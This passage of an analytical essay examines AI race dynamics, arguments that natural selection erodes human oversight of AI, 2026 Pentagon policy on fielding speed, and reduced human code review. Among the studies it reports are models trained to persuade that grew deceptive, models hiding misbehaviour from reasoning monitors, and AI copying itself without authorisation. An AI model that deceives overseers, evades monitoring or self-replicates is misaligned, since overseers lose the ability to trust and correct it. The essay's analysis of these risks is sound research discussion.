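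Supporters of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject that description, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide enough confidence, because the data centres would be hard to hide.

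One government's doubts about the danger can be enough to start a race. Suppose its leaders think they can easily control a superintelligence, and value being the only one to build it at 12 instead of 2. They will then race even if the other state holds back. The other state now gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it will race too.

Katzke and Futerman could answer that a government aware of the prize must also be aware of the danger, because both come from the system's power. But that only shows how bad a loss of control would be, and they take no position on how likely it is. A government confident in its engineers could accept their account of the damage and still race. The threat of attack is a better answer to such a government, because its leaders could trust their engineers and still fear a strike on their data centres. The threat will deter them only if they think their rival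 could destroy the project and would risk a war to do so.

Beliefs about the danger can change. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on the danger they perceive, and cite surveys, open letters and new safety institutes as evidence that concern is growing. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. All four lead companies in the race, so their statements are good evidence that people can take the danger seriously and keep racing. Their statements are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

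## The argument that natural selection works against human oversight

Race models explain why leaders might choose to cut safety, but the selection argument doesn't depend on that choice. If organisations that check AI less grow faster than the rest, unchecked AI will do a rising share of the world's work even if no leader changes their mind. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and was the lead author of the 2023 overview that treats military and corporate races together.

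### From variation to lost oversight

Natural selection doesn't require genes. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that are enough to produce it, and Hendrycks argues that AI meets them all:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies give their AI agents different jobs and different limits. One may tell its agent not to break the law, and another may tell it not to get caught.
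2. Retention: new versions resemble old ones. Developers reuse code, data and training methods, and they imitate rivals' successful products.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers drop an inaccurate agent and keep one that they would find hard to switch off.

If AI meets these conditions, some traits will spread, but oversight need not shrink. For that, Hendrycks adds a story about companies:

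1. AI becomes cheaper and more reliable than employees at more and more tasks, so companies delegate more to it.
2. Employees check its work carefully at first. Companies stop the checks "as months or years go by without the need for correction".
3. Companies give their agents vaguer goals, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
4. Agents with weak limits outperform agents with strict ones because they have more options, and agents that can mislead their overseers stay in use longer.
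5. Companies that refuse to go along lose business to those that do.

The second step is easy to believe, and it can be a mistake. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and reviewers find no errors. A system that errs 0.3 percent of the time would produce a clean run of that length about one time in 20. If the company then let it make a million decisions a year unchecked, it could expect 3,000 errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an error costs. If a check costs $1 and an error costs $200, checking pays only when the system errs more than 0.5 percent of the time, so a careful owner would also stop checking. If an error costs $10,000, checking pays above 0.01 percent, and 1,000 clean decisions are almost no evidence that the error rate is below that. Reviewers also count only the errors they can recognise.

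Hendrycks's historical evidence is about transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself by playing millions of games, was much stronger and harder to understand. Developers clearly gave up transparency for performance. But a chess program that nobody understands does little damage when it makes a mistake, so the example is weak evidence about what companies will do where mistakes cause serious damage.

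Hendrycks thinks AI will certainly undergo some natural selection, and that the open question is how strong it will be. He expects it to be stronger when there are many different agents, when they change quickly and when competition is intense.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, found an equation in 1970 for how fast a trait spreads. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

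change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* is any trait, *f* is how fast an individual multiplies, *f̄* is the population's average, and *z*′ is the trait in the individual's successors. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait multiply faster than average. The last term covers changes in the trait between individuals and their successors, giving more weight to individuals that multiply faster.

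To apply this to oversight, let *z* be 1 for a firm that uses AI without human review and 0 for a firm that keeps review. The average of *z*, weighted by sales, is then the market share of firms without review, which we can call *p*. Suppose firms without review grow 5 percent faster each quarter and no firm changes its practice, so the last term is zero. The covariance is then 0.05 × *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + 0.05*p*). The share rises by 0.05 percentage points in a quarter when *p* is 1 percent, and by 1.2 points when *p* is 50 percent.

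The last term matters when firms change their policy on review. If one in twenty of the firms without review restored it each quarter, perhaps after a near miss, going without review would not spread, even though it still made firms grow faster.

The equation is true of any population, whether of bacteria or banks, so it cannot be used to prove that firms without review grow faster. Researchers have to measure whether they do, and by how much.

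### AI systems and the firms that use them

Hendrycks applies natural selection to two populations, AI systems and organisations. AI systems spread when people copy and install them, and the worrying traits are deceptiveness and resistance to being switched off. Organisations spread by growing, and the worrying trait is a rule that lets AI act without approval.

Oversight can fail because of changes in the organizations that use AI or in the AI systems themselves, and either can happen without the other. A hospital might stop reviewing an honest and obedient AI system because it is so accurate, and patients would lose a human check even though no AI had evolved to be selfish. A bank might review every output but buy whichever system passes most often, and could end up with one that is good at hiding errors from its reviewers.

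An experiment with language models supports the worry about AI systems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. The models became more persuasive and less honest:

| Task | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
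| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, and real customers might punish a seller who lied to them. Still, a company that kept whichever model sold the most would have ended up with a more deceptive one without asking for deception.

The argument about organisations does not depend on AI being deceptive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict that once AI makes better and faster decisions, companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps becoming uncompetitive. They are also concerned about the later effects on economies, which serve people partly because they depend on people's work and spending. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers do about 70 percent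 of the spending. If AI did the work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted, and people would have less money and less power to press their demands through strikes or boycotts.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to stop training people for jobs that AI may soon take. This could weaken oversight even at a company that keeps its reviewers, since a junior lawyer who never drafts a contract will struggle to spot a bad clause in one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the AI led its users to act against their own values. People would still be on every team but have less influence over what it produced. These are forecasts, and neither paper measures how much business a company loses by keeping human review.

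### A market in which firms without review grow faster

The size of that loss determines whether selection takes a few years or several lifetimes. Suppose firms without review start with 1 percent of a market.

1. For every dollar of their sales, firms with review sell $99 worth.
2. If firms without review grow 5 percent faster, the ratio of their sales to the others' is multiplied by 1.05 each quarter.
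3. They have half the market when the two groups sell equal amounts, so the ratio must grow 99-fold.
4. That takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 quarters, which is more than 23 years.

With a 20 percent advantage, it takes about 25 quarters. But both advantages are large. A firm that grows 5 percent faster than its rivals each quarter gains almost 22 percent on them in a year, and one that grows 20 percent faster gains 107 percent. Skipping a check would have to save a great deal of time or money to give a firm either advantage.

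Skipping checks can also ruin a firm. If a fraction *q* of the firms without review fail each quarter, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − *q*) instead. The advantage disappears when *q* reaches about 4.8 percent, which makes that product 1.

| Faster growth per quarter | Extra chance of ruin per quarter | Quarters to reach half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 462 |
| 5% | 0 | 94 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 105 |
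| 5% | 2% | 161 |
| 5% | 4.8% | never |
| 20% | 4.8% | 35 |

A 4.8 percent chance of failure each quarter means that almost 18 percent of the firms fail each year, which would be obvious in most industries. A 0.5 percent chance, about 2 percent a year, delays the takeover by less than three years, so occasional bankruptcies are likely to do little to protect oversight.

Failures are a much stronger restraint if the firms fail together, as they might if they all relied on the same AI model. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each quarter of a fault that destroys 90 percent of their business at once. On average, their sales would still grow 3.1 percent faster than their rivals'. But because growth compounds, a group that loses 90 percent must grow tenfold to recover, and over a long period its typical advantage is only about 0.3 percent a quarter (ln 1.05 + 0.02 × ln 0.1).

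They may still come too late. If the shared fault destroyed the whole group, it would have an 85 percent chance of striking within the 94 quarters that a 5 percent advantage needs, but only a 40 percent chance within the 25 quarters that a 20 percent advantage needs. Selection also offers no protection against a disaster that ruins every firm equally, careful or not, because market shares would stay the same.

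### Whether AI development resembles domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore become selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet people have bred most of them to be friendly and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Selection in the wild favours traits that help wolves survive, but breeders can choose the traits they want in dogs. People still decide which AI systems to build, release and copy, so they can select against selfishness. Animals that escape and breed on their own go feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI that escaped and reproduced on its own could be very dangerous.

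They point to aviation, where safety improved amid fierce competition because passengers and regulators insisted on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection and replied that people often choose what competition forces them to choose, so a company that picks the most competitive AI is carrying out the market's natural selection. This is a good reply if customers reward dangerous traits, but it doesn't show that they do. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, Boudry notes that even hostile states have no use for an AI that turns on its makers.

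That gives a government a reason to want obedient AI, but not necessarily a reason to have an officer approve what the AI does. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a military could breed highly lethal systems while keeping full control of their reproduction, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Customers for office software may likewise prefer an agent that asks for approval less often, and developers who gave them one would be breeding AI for less oversight. The domestication reply is therefore a much better answer to the prediction that machines will become selfish than to the prediction that people will stop checking them.

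In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, three scientists who study evolution and AI, argued against comparing AI to farm animals. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which didn't help the animals escape, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The scientists also warned that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

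Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that chess programs have grown far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. He also argued that it doesn't matter if thousands of companies and hobbyists do the selecting, since thousands of farmers bred dogs and crops for different purposes. When a model deceives people, he added, its developer retrains it, so deception lowers its chances of being copied.

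Chess is a poor test because a chess program can only choose a move. Agents that write code and use the internet have more ways to cause trouble. Having many selectors does make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction, but some selectors will want systems that get past other people's controls, such as spam filters. Retraining can also backfire. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

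In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stressed that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, which makes rare catastrophic faults hard to find. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a developer's mistake can harm many more people than a breeder's because the developer may sell the same faulty system to millions of customers. Boudry's stronger point is that today's deceptive models did not evolve in the wild over many generations. Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating AI.

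### Models in which people do the selecting

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from a verbal argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a formal model in which people would copy and recommend the AIs that pleased them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. They would also tie AIs' rewards to results, using something like the contracts employers have with staff they can't watch all day. An AI that shirked would lose investment and die out.

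Papers from 2026 have begun to supply such models, and their results depend on how well people can judge what they are selecting. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Under certain conditions, including a minimum chance that each AI can reproduce itself unchanged, the population comes to consist of the AIs that score highest on whatever people reward. If deceiving the evaluators adds to the score, selection favours deception as well as ability, so an AI with 6 points of ability and 3 of deception would beat an honest one with 8. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of relying on human impressions. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar set-up where AI models with better scores on alignment tests contribute more to the next generation, whatever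 their value in real use.

Cowen's contracts have the same problem. An employer can reward only results they can observe, so a user who can't recognise a subtle error will reward work that contains it.

Lo and Zhao's model is more favourable to Cowen. In it, some AIs use part of their resources to help people, and others use everything to copy themselves. The selfish ones multiply faster until a shared failure, such as a fault in their common software, disables many at once. People then decide which to restore.

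This can favour the helpful AIs. For example, suppose they grow 10 percent in a normal period, the selfish ones grow 20 percent, and every tenth period brings a failure.

| After a failure | Helpful AIs after ten periods | Selfish AIs after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| People restore 80% of helpful and 10% of selfish AIs | 1.9 times as many | 0.5 times as many |
| People can't tell them apart and restore 45% of each | 1.1 times as many | 2.3 times as many |
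| Selfish AIs restore 80% of themselves | 1.9 times as many | 4.1 times as many |

Helpfulness wins only in the top row, where people judge accurately and the AIs depend on them. Lo and Zhao find that both conditions may erode. AIs may learn to restore themselves instead of depending on people. Careful judging also takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. This temptation applies directly to human oversight, because a company that pays people to find faults in a widely used model bears the whole cost, and its competitors get a better model too.

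These models supply the mathematics that Cowen complained the argument lacked, and they show that having people choose among AI systems isn't enough to guarantee a good result. They don't settle the dispute, because nobody has measured how accurately people select real AI systems.

### Elimination and copying in war and business

Selection works fastest when losers are eliminated, so battle seems the ideal case. Suppose 1 percent of a group of warships fire automatically, and each battle sinks half the ships that wait for a captain's order but only a tenth of the automatic ones. The ratio of automatic ships to the others grows 1.8-fold with each battle, so automatic ships make up half of the survivors after about eight battles. Firms with a 5 percent advantage each quarter needed 94 quarters to reach half from the same starting share.

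But few navies have fought a fleet battle since 1945. Between wars, officers and politicians choose weapons based on exercises, budgets and other countries' wars, so the process is more like selective breeding than natural selection.

States rarely disappear either. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 deaths among some 200 states that have existed since 1816. About three-quarters were violent, but hardly any of those came after 1945. Businesses disappear far more often. According to government statistics, about half of new US businesses close within five years. Most of them are small, though, and a closure caused by higher rent isn't evidence about AI review.

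Even among businesses, competition removes inefficiency slowly. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If a 5 percent disadvantage quickly drove firms out, these gaps could not last. This is good evidence against the prediction that every company that keeps human review will soon go out of business.

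Copying can spread a practice without removing any firms. Suppose firms with and without review grow equally fast, but each quarter 5 percent of those with review drop it. Firms without review would go from 1 percent to half the market in about 13 quarters, far sooner than they would through a 5 percent growth advantage. In the Price equation, copying belongs to the last term.

Armies have long copied one another. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, Prussia rebuilt it, borrowing heavily from French methods. France in turn studied the Prussian system after losing to Prussia in 1871. Chile hired German officers to reform its army in 1885, two years after winning a war, so a country doesn't have to lose before it copies. Companies can be slower to copy. When Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile firms free advice on standard management methods, productivity rose 17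 percent in a year. The methods were publicly known, but many owners had not heard of them or doubted that they would help.

Boudry and Friederich argue that copying between companies makes AI development less like biological evolution, in which most organisms inherit traits only from their parents. This weakens the analogy but doesn't make oversight safer, because managers may copy the wrong practices. Suppose firms without review grow 5 percent faster but 6 percent of them fail each quarter. Selection alone would slowly eliminate them. But a manager who looks only at surviving rivals will see that those without review grow faster, and may drop review too.

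The effects of copying are easier to reverse than those of elimination. A company that dropped human review because its rivals did can restore it after an accident, as long as it still employs people who understand the work, but a navy can't get back a ship that was sunk while its captain was checking the target.

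## How governments use the race to justify faster fielding

Armies copy companies as well as one another. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI at the pace of the companies that sell it.

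### The memorandum of January 2026

Four of Hegseth's orders matter most for human oversight:

- The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a main criterion when they choose a model.
- Seven leading projects must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI and how long their work cycles take.
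- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of things that may slow the department down includes security approvals, testing and certification.
- Within 180 days, which meant by 8 July, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". A supplier could then no longer forbid a military application that the law permits.

The first three orders concern fielding speed, and none requires officers to approve strikes faster or to stop approving them. But the models will be used in such decisions, since one of the seven projects covers AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An officer who needs six weeks to learn where a model tends to go wrong won't have enough time if a new model arrives every month.

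Hegseth acknowledged that haste carries risks, but he wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. He didn't estimate either risk.

Whether Hegseth is right depends on what the model is used for. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 tasks a day, and a new model makes errors in 3 percent of them while the old one makes errors in 5 percent. Testing the new model for 60 more days would then lead to 1,200 avoidable errors. If those tests had a 1 percent chance of catching a grave fault, waiting would be worthwhile only if the fault could do more harm than 120,000 ordinary errors. A fault that serious is hard to imagine in software that summarises reports, but a fault in software that recommends targets could lead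 to an attack on an ally. Hegseth applied the same judgement and the same 30-day standard to both.

### Business as the model for the military

Hegseth told the department to adopt the AI industry's method of competition between small teams with open measures of results, which he called "the engine of commercial AI leadership". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink likewise told every leader "to dismantle barriers".

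People who say that companies must drop human checks often cite warfare, where the slower side loses. Hegseth, in turn, cites companies to explain why the military must hurry. Neither comparison is evidence that hurrying helps.

Some of the commercial method should carry over to the military. Hegseth wants updates to reach troops "faster than the enemy can adapt", which is close to what Boyd recommended, and a team that hears from its users weekly will usually improve its product sooner than one that hears from them yearly. But a military gets poorer feedback than a company, which soon loses customers if it releases a bad product. The Pentagon can find out within days whether its staff use a tool, but it fights too seldom to find out as quickly whether the tool helps to win. Hegseth wants funding to depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". Usage is much easier to measure in peacetime,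 so a popular tool may stay funded ahead of a better one.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials. Hegseth listed this kind of testing among possible barriers. The directive is department policy, not a statute, and his published memorandum contains no exception for it, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive its tests.

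President Trump ordered the update of the directive on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He justified faster adoption partly by claiming that rivals use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but gave no examples. The argument predates his memorandum. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the view that the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

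Trump also required military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, and ordered officials to write standard testing methods within 120 days. Even so, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a change from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the 90-day timetable. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. He had a humanitarian reason and a military one, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the military one from his letter. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to US forces. An enemy would therefore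 have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Others, including Noah Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wanted a narrow revision.

The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. On 30 September Hegseth announced the organisation that will field the weapons, an Autonomous Warfare Command meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots in all the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants it in place by 1 October 2027. The command needs new legislation, but its planners wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

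Some members of Congress want to write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the weapon to record how it selected its targets. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defence bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules statutory, but it does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" for planning attacks. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it could not waive the tests once they became law, even if their wording stayed the same.

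### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's order on contracts soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

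In June Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all the national security agencies. His memorandum, NSPM-11, requires them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though it permits exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees the first of these clauses as a direct result of the dispute, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

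The race is a poor argument for contract terms that allow "any lawful use" of a model, because ruling out autonomous weapons doesn't delay the model's delivery. Anthropic and the government disagreed about who decides how the military uses the model. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than government policy.

The government's argument about dependability is better. Claude was reportedly running inside Maven when the war with Iran began, and no commander wants a supplier to be able to withdraw a tool during an operation. But the people who built a model are often the first to discover what is wrong with it. If Anthropic or a competitor found a dangerous fault in a model the military was using, the company would need the government's approval to change the model. Officials could approve changes quickly if they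 prepared for such requests, but the process could be slow if they treated every request as an attempt to interfere.

### What China does

Trump's claim about careless rivals is hard to check, because Chinese leaders debate military policy in private. The public evidence mostly concerns civilian rules. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, collects much of it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri finds that Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips, while warning of "unprecedented risks".

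Chinese regulators loosened a draft regulation on generative AI before issuing the final version in July 2023. The draft would have required every service to get a licence in advance and to guarantee that its output was true. The final version dropped both requirements but kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the requirement to respect "core socialist values". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage.

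This is decent evidence that the Chinese government, like the American one, gives up some regulation to compete. It is very weak evidence about whether Chinese officers approve strikes. The Chinese government also still cares about control, since it relaxed the rules that slowed companies down but kept those that protect the Party, such as political checks on chatbots.

### Whether there is a race

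People who deny that there is an AI arms race usually mean either that military spending does not fit the term or that nobody can win.

In 2021, Scharre argued that military spending on AI was far too low to count as an arms race. Political scientists usually reserve that term for rivals whose military spending rises unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. That argument has weakened, because the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, out of a total of nearly $1 trillion. The two figures cover different things, and the second is still only a little over 1 percent of the total, but it is a large increase. Most of the money spent on AI is also outside military budgets. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into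 Chinese AI in 2024, according to figures Abiri cites.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that the United States and China compete, but deny that the competition has a finish line. The space race had one because somebody could be first on the Moon. They argue that a lead in AI is temporary, and that a country could make it permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival.

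They add that the leader helps its rivals catch up. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Rivals also train their models on answers from the leader's models. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

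Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also concede that self-improving AI could give a lasting lead, but only if each improvement makes the next one easier, and in most technologies improvements get harder.

A race can be dangerous even without a finish line, which Arbel and Tokson are right to say AI lacks. The competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914 had no finish line either. Each country cared about how many ships it would have in service on the day a war began. Arbel and Tokson's better point is that talk of a race can itself create a security dilemma, because the rival's response appears to confirm it. If so, Hegseth's memorandum contributes to the race as well as responding to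 it.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri sets aside the question of whether "race" is the right word. He asks whether a government that gives up safety rules in order to win would get what it wants, and finds that it must assume three things:

1. A period of faster work produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

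He rejects all three. On the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards for cars created Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. His own account of China complicates this argument, because regulators in Beijing apparently believed that a general licence would slow companies down.

Abiri's best evidence is on the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. American developers had roughly ten times as much computing power throughout. He concludes that leads last for months, and that governments are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

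China probably caught up less than these scores suggest. When two models come close to full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one still makes twice as many mistakes as the other. Votes on chatbot answers are also weak evidence of a model's skill at planning a campaign or breaking into a network.

Leads may not vanish even if each advance spreads within months, because the leading country has moved on by the time the others catch up. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of matching a given model fell by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's money could afford to match the leader's current model in about 23 months (ln 10 / ln(1/0.3) is 1.9 years). By then the leader would have made 23 months of further progress. In practice rivals also copy, which shortens the delay but need not eliminate it.

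New weapons have often given only a brief advantage. Hegseth named the team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command after the battle of Agincourt. English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army there in 1415, but France won the Hundred Years' War, as Vincent points out in a later article on the team.

### The best case for speed

An advocate of speed can accept that knowledge leaks and that the race has no end, and use both points to argue for faster fielding. If rivals copy each advance within months, a country that stops for eight months may lose its whole lead. If the competition never ends, a war could start at any time, and the United States would not choose when. Its forces would then fight with what they had in service, and a better model still awaiting approval would be no use to them.

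The war in Ukraine supports the case for faster fielding. Drone makers and the engineers who jam drones respond to each other within weeks, so a drone that spends two years in approval is out of date when it arrives. Hegseth said in September that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Waiting also carries risks for troops, who keep using older equipment that may be worse.

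This is a strong argument against approvals that take years, but a much weaker one against tests that take weeks. Suppose American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Chinese military starts using each new Chinese model after one month. The last column shows how far ahead of the Chinese military's models the Pentagon's would be.

| Time from release to use in the Pentagon | Pentagon's position |
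|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months ahead |
| 3 months | 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | 15 months behind |

Cutting the delay from two years to three months turns a large deficit into a comfortable lead. Cutting it further to one month, as the 30-day standard would, adds only two months to that lead and removes two months in which testers might find a serious fault.

The delay from testing also doesn't build up from one model to the next. A department that tests every model for 90 days always uses models that are 90 days old or a little older, whether it has tested two of them or twenty. If companies release models more often than every three months, the department needs enough testers to work on several at once, but the Pentagon can hire them.

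## How commercial competition reduces human review of AI work

Companies that use AI can hire more people to check its work, but they often don't hire enough. Suppose a software team has 20 hours a week to review changes to its code. If its programmers submit 40 changes, the reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each. If AI tools double the number of changes and the team hires no more reviewers, they can spend only 15 minutes on each. The same would happen at a company with no competitors, so shorter reviews aren't by themselves a sign of competitive pressure.

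### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90 percent of all changes as written by AI.

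The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
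| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer's silent approvals doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. If reviewers had read the extra changes as carefully as before and found as much to criticise, their comments would have doubled too. Still, a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since the reviewer may have had nothing to add.

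The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61. If every change in the 20-hour example were of median length, the team would have to read 244 lines an hour instead of 70.

Despite all this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But developers revert a change only when someone notices that it broke something, so the revert rate misses security holes that nobody has found. It also misses any faults that developers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and it doesn't measure whether anyone at the company still understands the code.

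The number of bad changes can also grow while their share stays the same. If developers revert 2 percent of changes, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month has 20 bad ones to undo, and one that makes 3,100 has 62. If customers run into each fault before the company undoes it, they have about three times as many problems.

Most code changes can be reversed, so a company can reasonably release some of them unread and undo the bad ones later. That doesn't work for a change that exposes customers' private data, because undoing the change won't get the data back.

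### Whether more code brings more business

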